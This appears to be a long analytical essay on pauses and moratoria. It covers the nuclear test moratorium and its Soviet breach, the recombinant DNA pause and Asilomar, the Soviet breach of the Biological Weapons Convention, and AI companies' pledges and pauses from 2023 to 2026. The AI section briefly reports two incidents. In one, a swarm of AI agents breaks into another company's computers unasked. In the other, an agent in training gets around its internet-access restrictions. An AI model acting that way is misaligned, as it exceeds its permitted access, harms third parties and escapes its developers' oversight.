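By the summer of 1961 both sides were thinking about testing again. A scientific panel told President Kennedy there was no urgent need, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, disagreed. In late July Kennedy ordered preparations for tests to be held no earlier than 1962. A few days later he told his advisers that the United States "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he worried about opinion at the United Nations. India had just warned that any country that resumed testing would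 be "primarily responsible" for the consequences, as Stevenson (1961) noted in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*.

American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet leaders had probably been hoping that the United States would test first and take the blame, according to the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (7 September 1961). The agencies believed that when no American tests came, the Soviet Union decided in late July to go ahead at sites it had been preparing for many months. If so, fear of being blamed for testing first had helped to maintain the pause, since each side would rather have tested second.

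The Soviet Union announced its decision to resume testing on the evening of 30 August, Washington time. American intelligence had learned of the announcement shortly beforehand, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. According to a message in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, the first bomb exploded in Kazakhstan 32 hours after the broadcast, and three acoustic stations detected it. American analysts first estimated its yield at 150 kilotons, but lists of Soviet tests now give 16 kilotons.

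The same lists include 57 Soviet tests that autumn, though some American accounts give 45. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of 50 megatons, equivalent to 50 million tons of TNT. It was more than three times as powerful as the largest American test, and its flash was visible 1,000 kilometres away.

The Soviet Union could not have arranged so many tests in a few weeks, and the British Foreign Office said that the Russians must have been preparing while they were still negotiating. If a series took a year to prepare, as Khrushchev said, the preparations would have begun in about autumn 1960, before Kennedy took office. But he was arguing against a one-year pause at the time and may have exaggerated.

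On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric test ban without inspectors. After a third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. "What choice did we have?" he said later. "They had spit in our eye three times." He wanted the first American explosion to be larger than the first Soviet one, but the Atomic Energy Commission could not arrange that in time. The bomb it exploded on 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons. American tests in the atmosphere did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones.

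### Whether it was a breach

The Soviet Union blamed the West for its decision to resume testing. In a letter to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, summarised in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 65332*, Khrushchev cited a "sharp intensification of military preparations" by NATO. The two sides were then in a crisis over West Berlin, and Kennedy was building up American forces. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations also told an American colleague that the United States had tested over a hundred weapons and the Soviet Union only 70. The American total was nearer 200.

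The Soviet Union could also point out that no agreement was in force. The American offer of 1958 had lapsed, and Eisenhower had declared the United States free to test. The country was making its own preparations, and France had tested four times.

But the Soviet promise of August 1959 was still in force. The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) reported that the Soviet Union would be free of its pledge "only in the case of resumption" of tests by the Western powers. The United States and Britain had not resumed testing. France had held no tests before the pledge, so its later tests could hardly count as a resumption, and the Soviet Union had kept the pause for eighteen months after the first French explosion. At Geneva an American delegate said that France had held no tests since the Soviet warning of May.

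When the Soviet Union broke the informal pause, it violated its own promise but not a treaty. Eisenhower's statement of December 1959 had made this easier to excuse, because it let Khrushchev argue that the Americans had abandoned the pause first. Eisenhower never used the freedom to resume testing that the statement gave him.

The Soviet Union resumed testing openly, in the air, where explosions were easiest to detect. Years of argument about hidden explosions had not prepared the United States for this. A network of seismic stations would have given no warning, because it could detect explosions but not the preparations for them.

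### What the Soviet Union gained

The tests gave the Soviet Union useful knowledge. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union most urgently wanted to develop defences against missiles, but also wanted lighter warheads, more powerful bombs and designs that used less uranium and plutonium. The agencies thought it very unlikely that new designs could become working weapons within a few months.

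In December 1961 American and British experts judged that the United States still had the overall advantage. They thought the Soviet Union might take the lead in two or three years, but only if the United States did not test in the atmosphere. The United States therefore had years to respond, and even its slow return to atmospheric testing took only eight months. In April 1962 another group of American analysts concluded that a Soviet breakthrough was unlikely. They thought missile defences might protect a few places such as Moscow, but that the United States could defeat them with decoys.

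These American estimates were based on limited information, but they point to the same reason the breach was not decisive. Both countries already had hydrogen bombs and forces large enough to devastate each other. More tests could improve those weapons but could not give either side something the other lacked, as a first atomic bomb would have done in 1943.

The political gains were also limited. The agencies thought Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West into concessions on Berlin, but Western troops stayed there. The UN General Assembly urged him not to explode the 50-megaton bomb, and he lost the credit for having stopped testing first in 1958. He also freed Kennedy to test without taking the blame for ending the moratorium. Together, the Soviet Union and the United States tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

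### The limited treaty of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments keener to reach an agreement, but they still differed over inspections. Khrushchev would accept two or three a year. The Americans asked for eight to ten, though Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five. By then, new research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Americans had feared. Khrushchev took this as proof that inspectors were unnecessary.

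They solved the problem by leaving out underground tests. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted the idea of banning tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which the United States had proposed several times since 1959. Each country could monitor such a ban from outside the other's territory. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and the treaty helped him isolate it.

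The treaty required much less trust than the moratorium had. A country that kept it could still improve its weapons through underground tests, so it lost little if its rival cheated, and the rival gained little. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued in 1962 that under such a treaty the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

For the same reason, the treaty did little to slow the arms race. It ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it, which benefited public health, but underground tests became routine. France and China refused to join. France conducted 50 more atmospheric tests and China conducted 23, yet the treaty survived.

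The treaty also allowed a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject endangered that party's supreme interests. The US Senate wanted this option in case China began testing. It approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### Readiness as insurance

The Joint Chiefs could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. They supported it on conditions that included continued underground testing and better monitoring. The Atomic Energy Commission had meanwhile drawn up plans to maintain strong laboratories and be ready to resume atmospheric testing at short notice.

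The readiness programme, known as Safeguard C, maintained facilities in Nevada, in Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific, with ships, aircraft and a dedicated staff. Congress ended it in 1993. Burr and Montford put its total cost at between $1.6 billion and $3 billion, or roughly $50 million to $100 million a year.

The programme was meant to shorten the head start that a defector could gain. In the earlier example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a party that expects the other side to take eight months to respond to a breach keeps the pause only if it values next month's payoff at 92% or more of this month's. If the delay is two months, 71% is enough. Readiness can therefore help deter a breach as well as limit the damage from one.

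Staying ready to resume testing also has a drawback, since a country that can respond to a breach within weeks can commit one just as quickly. Its rival may not be able to tell insurance from preparation for a breach. In 1961 the British had accused the Soviet Union of such preparation. Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere after 1963, but this is weak evidence that Safeguard C worked, because both could still test underground.

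## Two pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and biological weapons

An experiment in a biology laboratory is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, yet two pauses of the 1970s relied on biologists and governments to keep their word. In 1974 molecular biologists put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. They appear to have kept this moratorium for seven months, until they agreed on safety rules. In 1972 governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a permanent ban, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale.

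### The letter of July 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and one version of the experiment would have put its DNA into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

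By 1973 new methods had made DNA much easier to join. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. Other laboratories were by then requesting materials for the kind of experiment he had given up, and he recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked."

Berg met six colleagues in April 1974, and on 26 July they published a letter in *Science* with four more signatories. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

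- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, if they did not already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or to DNA from other viruses

Berg and colleagues asked scientists only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and they sought no limits on the rest of molecular biology. The moratorium was to last until researchers had tried to evaluate the hazards and settled some of the open questions. Berg and colleagues also called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the NIH to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines. They acknowledged that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

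The response was mixed. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of biologists a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions in some areas. In Britain, Ephraim Anderson complained that the letter was pompous. *Nature* had left out a word when it printed the letter, so the letter seemed to ban research he had been doing for years.

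The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium despite the protests, but this is hard to confirm because nobody inspected their laboratories.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. Berg had chosen the final list of about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries. David Baltimore, another organiser, warned them that if they could not agree, there was no one else to turn to.

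On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, an organiser, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge promoted the use of weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that more work could resume.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and predicted that the government would insist on a say. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

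The next morning a large majority voted to resume work with safeguards and declared that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the organisers' statement as a whole, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the letter. A day later an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. In May the National Academy of Sciences approved the final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

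The NIH published full guidelines in 1976, which required stricter containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few altogether. According to *Pathogen Security*, the guidelines governed all recombinant DNA work at institutions that received federal money for it. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily and that the fears of 1975 were greatly overstated. The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978.

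### Why the moratorium held

The moratorium was short, and its end depended on progress rather than a fixed date. Scientists knew a conference would soon discuss what to allow, so a laboratory that waited could expect to resume most of its work. A laboratory that broke the moratorium shortly before the conference would have gained only a few weeks.

Even so, the moratorium would probably not have held if each laboratory had decided independently. Suppose 50 laboratories could have done the forbidden experiments. By the formula for completion probability, a 90% chance that all of them would hold back for seven months requires a monthly risk of defection below 0.03% for each laboratory. If the moratorium was as complete as the National Library of Medicine believes, the laboratories probably shared strong reasons to hold back.

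The pause on recombinant DNA research held partly because scientists gain credit by publishing. A biologist who did a forbidden experiment in secret could not claim the discovery without admitting the breach. He would also have needed his colleagues' approval for his next grant, since the NIH distributed money on the advice of scientists in the same field. The community was small enough for its leaders to know most of its members. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had a head start because they had developed a leading method of joining DNA, had both signed the letter calling for the pause.

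Researchers also depended on each other for materials. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson, who ran a rival laboratory, listed ways to force him to share them. Lewis sent samples the next month, but the NIH eventually introduced the kind of agreement he wanted.

The scientists also shared an interest in avoiding laws. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". One reckless laboratory could have brought those restrictions on every laboratory, including itself.

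*Time* compared Berg's appeal with the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939. Berg had official backing that Szilard lacked, and he did not have to worry that an enemy would use the delay to win a war. A laboratory that broke the moratorium might have made a discovery a few months early, but it could not have stopped others from working in the field. Large profits were also some way off. Boyer did not help found Genentech, the first company built on the technique, until 1976. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* suggests that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do.

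### What the biologists left out

Critics object to how few people decided and how little they discussed. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent the conference an open letter asking it to continue the moratorium until the public could take part. The participants never formally discussed it, and Brenner later said that most people "just read and threw away" the letter. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's main legacy was this model of scientists governing themselves, rather than any particular rule.

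The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Baltimore said in his opening remarks that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to address that. One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left this out, partly because some participants saw a ban on any research as a threat to free inquiry. Berg instead proposed a sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and the participants adopted it.

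Soon afterwards Baltimore said at a meeting that a treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea. An official from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency phoned to tell him that one already existed and that it covered new weapons.

The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, since the scientists had only three and a half days and could barely agree on laboratory safety. But their rules could protect people only from accidents. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to use recombinant DNA in weapons. At the end of the conference, a spokesman for the Soviet delegates said a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

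### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed an international ban. The Soviet Union first opposed the idea but changed its position in 1971. According to Leitenberg's statement for the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Soviet and American negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection.

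Governments signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto action there, as Baruch had feared in 1946.

The Soviet leadership had decided to cheat before it signed. At the end of 1971 the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of a programme that dated from 1928. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites belonging to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin mass production if a major war seemed likely. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a similar total,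 with nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover and five more under the military.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the expansion largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up with the West. He supposedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to overcome opposition from defence ministry officials who thought it achieved little and was unnecessary given the growth of Soviet nuclear forces.

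Much of this evidence comes from former Biopreparat scientists, who were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. The Russian government still keeps military documents from the time secret, so historians have to infer the leaders' motives.

### Why Soviet officials suspected the Americans

Nixon's decision did not convince everyone in Moscow that American biological weapons work had stopped. The Americans destroyed their weapons in front of the press, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, but he complained that the visit was superficial. Empty buildings could not rule out work elsewhere, and Soviet officials came to argue that the Americans had moved it to universities and private companies.

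Soviet institutions had reasons to encourage this belief. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas about compulsory briefings at which officers of the KGB, the security service, said that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some of the scientists saw the briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces win money for new weapons. Officers may also have judged the United States by their own country. In 1970 an American army journal published a speculative article on a new kind of biological weapon. A similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea.

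The United States made matters worse by deceiving Soviet intelligence. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding it false information since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a secret American programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of the year.

Historians differ over how much harm the deception did. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a report on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, says Soviet officials seem to have increased production of one weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. Leitenberg told Congress two years later that the deception had not affected the decision to break the treaty. He based this on interviews with former officials and scientists, and noted that later Central Committee papers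 never mention the deception. Both could be right, since a false report might have changed how much the Soviet Union produced without being the reason it broke the treaty.

Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. If they told the Soviet leaders, the leaders may have seen American restraint as an opportunity, as a greedy party does in Baliga and Sjöström's model of inspections. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that better relations with the West would be temporary, and that military programmes would allow a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. But many of the scientists and officers who carried out the Soviet programme may have believed they were catching up with the Americans. Inspections in both countries could have given them reason to doubt this.

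### How the programme came to light

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980 but never made a formal complaint to the Security Council. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, for years found the Soviet explanation plausible. He led a team to the city in 1992 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

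Western governments got much better evidence in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates his defection to October and Zilinskas to March. In March 1990 the American and British governments privately asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Their leaders and diplomats raised the issue as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed.

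Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, became leader of an independent Russia at the end of 1991. Under American pressure, he publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. He also acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. He promised to close the programme and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts.

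That September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological sites to visitors. Talks on how to do this collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three military laboratories remained closed to outsiders. Western aid programmes did gain access to many former Biopreparat institutes and found them doing civilian work. Russia denies having biological weapons, but Western officials still doubt that it complies with the treaty, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

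### Why the convention survived

| | Recombinant DNA moratorium | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Seven months | Permanent |
| Gain from a breach | Credit for an earlier discovery | An extra weapon for a country that already had nuclear weapons |
| Visibility | Publishing the result would reveal the breach | Strong evidence came 14 years after the treaty took effect |
| Punishment | Loss of reputation and perhaps of grants | Diplomatic pressure, with a Soviet veto in the Security Council |

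Biologists could manage without inspectors while governments could not, perhaps because a scientist earns no credit for a secret discovery, but a secret biological weapon keeps its military value. The Soviet case also shows that a pause can be broken even when the advantage is small. Some Soviet officers doubted that the weapons were useful, but the programme brought money and influence to the people who ran it.

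The small advantage did limit the consequences. Leitenberg found that Soviet biological weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the convention allowed it to keep researching vaccines and other defences.

The Americans therefore had little reason to resume their own programme even when they knew about the Soviet one. Suppose leaving the Soviet programme unanswered did them 1 unit of harm, while rebuilding their own did 2, because it would be expensive and encourage smaller countries to do the same. They would then keep the treaty even if they were certain the Soviet Union was cheating. These numbers are invented, but they fit Nixon's decision to give up the weapons before he had any Soviet promise.

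Secrecy also protected the convention. Other countries could not respond to a breach they did not know about, so the Soviet programme did not lead them to break the convention one after another, the way people join a riot in Granovetter's model. By the time Pasechnik defected, the Soviet Union was weakening and Western governments could hope to end its programme through diplomacy.

Imperiale and Casadevall note that 188 states now belong to the convention and that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent since it took effect. The convention may be only part of the reason, because a 1925 agreement had already banned the use of such weapons and many governments thought them unreliable. The convention failed from the start as a pause in development, because one of its main parties never stopped developing the weapons.

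A pause in a race for a decisive lead would be much less likely to survive such a breach. In the earlier example of the Allies and Germany, a country that feared its rival's monopoly on the bomb had to be about 98% confident of that rival's restraint. With so much at stake, suspicion of a programme like the Soviet one could alone make a country resume work.

Late discovery would also be far more dangerous. If secret work had a 1% chance each month of producing a decisive lead, it would have about a 6% chance of doing so within six months. Over 14 years, the time the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden, the chance would be about 82%, and the other parties might learn of the breach only when they could no longer respond.

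## AI companies' pledges and pauses, 2023 to 2026

In 1974 biologists put off some experiments for seven months in response to a published letter. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, tried the same method on 22 March 2023, when it published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 eight days earlier.

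### The six-month letter

The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They wanted all the main developers to pause in a way that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose a pause if the companies did not act quickly. No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he made no commitment to his rivals. Google released its PaLM 2 model in May, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, released Claude 2 in July. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

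No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in those six months. This is poor evidence that the letter worked, because OpenAI's rivals were still trying to catch up with GPT-4. A limit set at the level of the leader's best model lets everyone else catch up, so the leader has the most to lose by accepting it.

Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to gain from continuing their experiments, signed Berg's letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, though they also had more reason than the biologists to doubt the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called the letter premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports his argument that the models of 2023 could not deceive people, run cyberattacks or pursue goals coherently, and that studying their dangers was like trying to learn human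 psychology from bacteria.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The promise did not depend on what rivals did. A company could rationally make such a promise if it thought losing control would be bad enough, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. Supporters of such policies also hoped that other companies would copy them and that governments could then turn common practice into law. Some companies did copy them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could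 not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped the promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI explains that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

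This reasoning is supported by the RAND model, in which one reckless racer endangers everyone. The argument is weaker if the danger comes from the finished system, since a company that pauses at least avoids being the one that loses control. Close races are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but no company in a close race has a significant lead, so none would meet the new condition.

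The following numerical example is based on a reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If both race and are equally likely to finish first, the chance is 70%. If Anthropic stopped while its rival raced, the chance would fall by 10 points to 60%.

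Whether Anthropic should keep a joint pause then depends on how much the pause would improve safety. If it would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%, Anthropic needs to be 50% confident that its rival will keep the pause. If it would raise the chance only to 82%, Anthropic needs to be 83% confident. If Anthropic thought its own chance of success was 95%, it would do better to break the pause even if it were certain that its rival would keep it. Another reader guessed that Amodei considers disaster very unlikely as long as his company is first. If every company thinks this about itself, each one sees a prisoner's dilemma, even if they all agree that the race is dangerous.

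### Calls for a joint slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the option of a verifiable pause. The call came in *When AI builds itself*, a document co-written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. The company offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a piece by a software developer in Tech Trenches, dismissed the offer at the time as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

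A company that offers to pause if every other company agrees gives up nothing until they do. The offer can still reassure the others in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to pause if the rest do. Its weakness is that a single refusal releases everyone.

In July employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills but had not asked them to attack Hugging Face.

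By September the heads of both companies were talking about slowing down together. Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Ball writes that two developments had changed his mind since 2023: recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do.

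Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon did the same. Amodei acknowledged that outside evaluators were needed because, although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

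### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI had begun pausing some of its work before Amodei's essay appeared. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post "Path to Astra". Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

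OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards.

Anthropic's largest halt began in November. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict text and acquires most of its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft.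 Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* contrasts this wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

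| Halt | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release, and one large run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the large run | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident of new safeguards | Work on less capable models |
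| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Sales of models already released |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days for each model | Research on safety, security and alignment |

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) opens with the halt on releases, the part customers were most likely to notice. Anthropic had held a model back before. In October Amodei wrote that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

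None of these was a coordinated pause. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop and when to resume, and neither had promised the other anything, so a rival that kept working broke no agreement.

### A common limit on prediction

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a coordinated pause, in which developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Altman backed the proposal the same day.

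Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenAI takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages these values over the whole text. Better models have lower scores. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in AI research, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.70 means about 50%.

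The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI has seen at different scores:

| Log-perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
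| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

Pachocki wrote that nobody could have been sure beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could produce many improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers can improve monitoring.

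This kind of limit would end when developers reached a safety milestone, so it would avoid the unravelling that a fixed end date can cause. It would also be harder to evade than a limit on computing power. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several.

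But companies would need to measure perplexity on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. They would also have to trust each other's results or let someone else run the test. And a low score comes mainly from pretraining, whereas later training can draw many more abilities out of the same model, so a company could stop at the limit and still make its model more dangerous.

OpenAI published its own scores to start the process, although Pachocki accepted that they would give competitors a clearer view of where the company stood. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, such openness can also make a close race more dangerous.

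On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a more general version of the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become compared with people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the models.

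Altman and Brockman wrote that they were making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They gave the September pause as an example, and said it had come "at a real competitive cost". In stag hunt terms, they were complaining that they could not tell how likely their rivals were to cooperate. They named no threshold, date or body to enforce the limits. In the X post that accompanied the statement, Altman called it "a high-level idea" (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

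### Why the companies cannot simply sign an agreement

Competing companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The European Union's treaty rules on competition specifically mention agreements that limit technical development.

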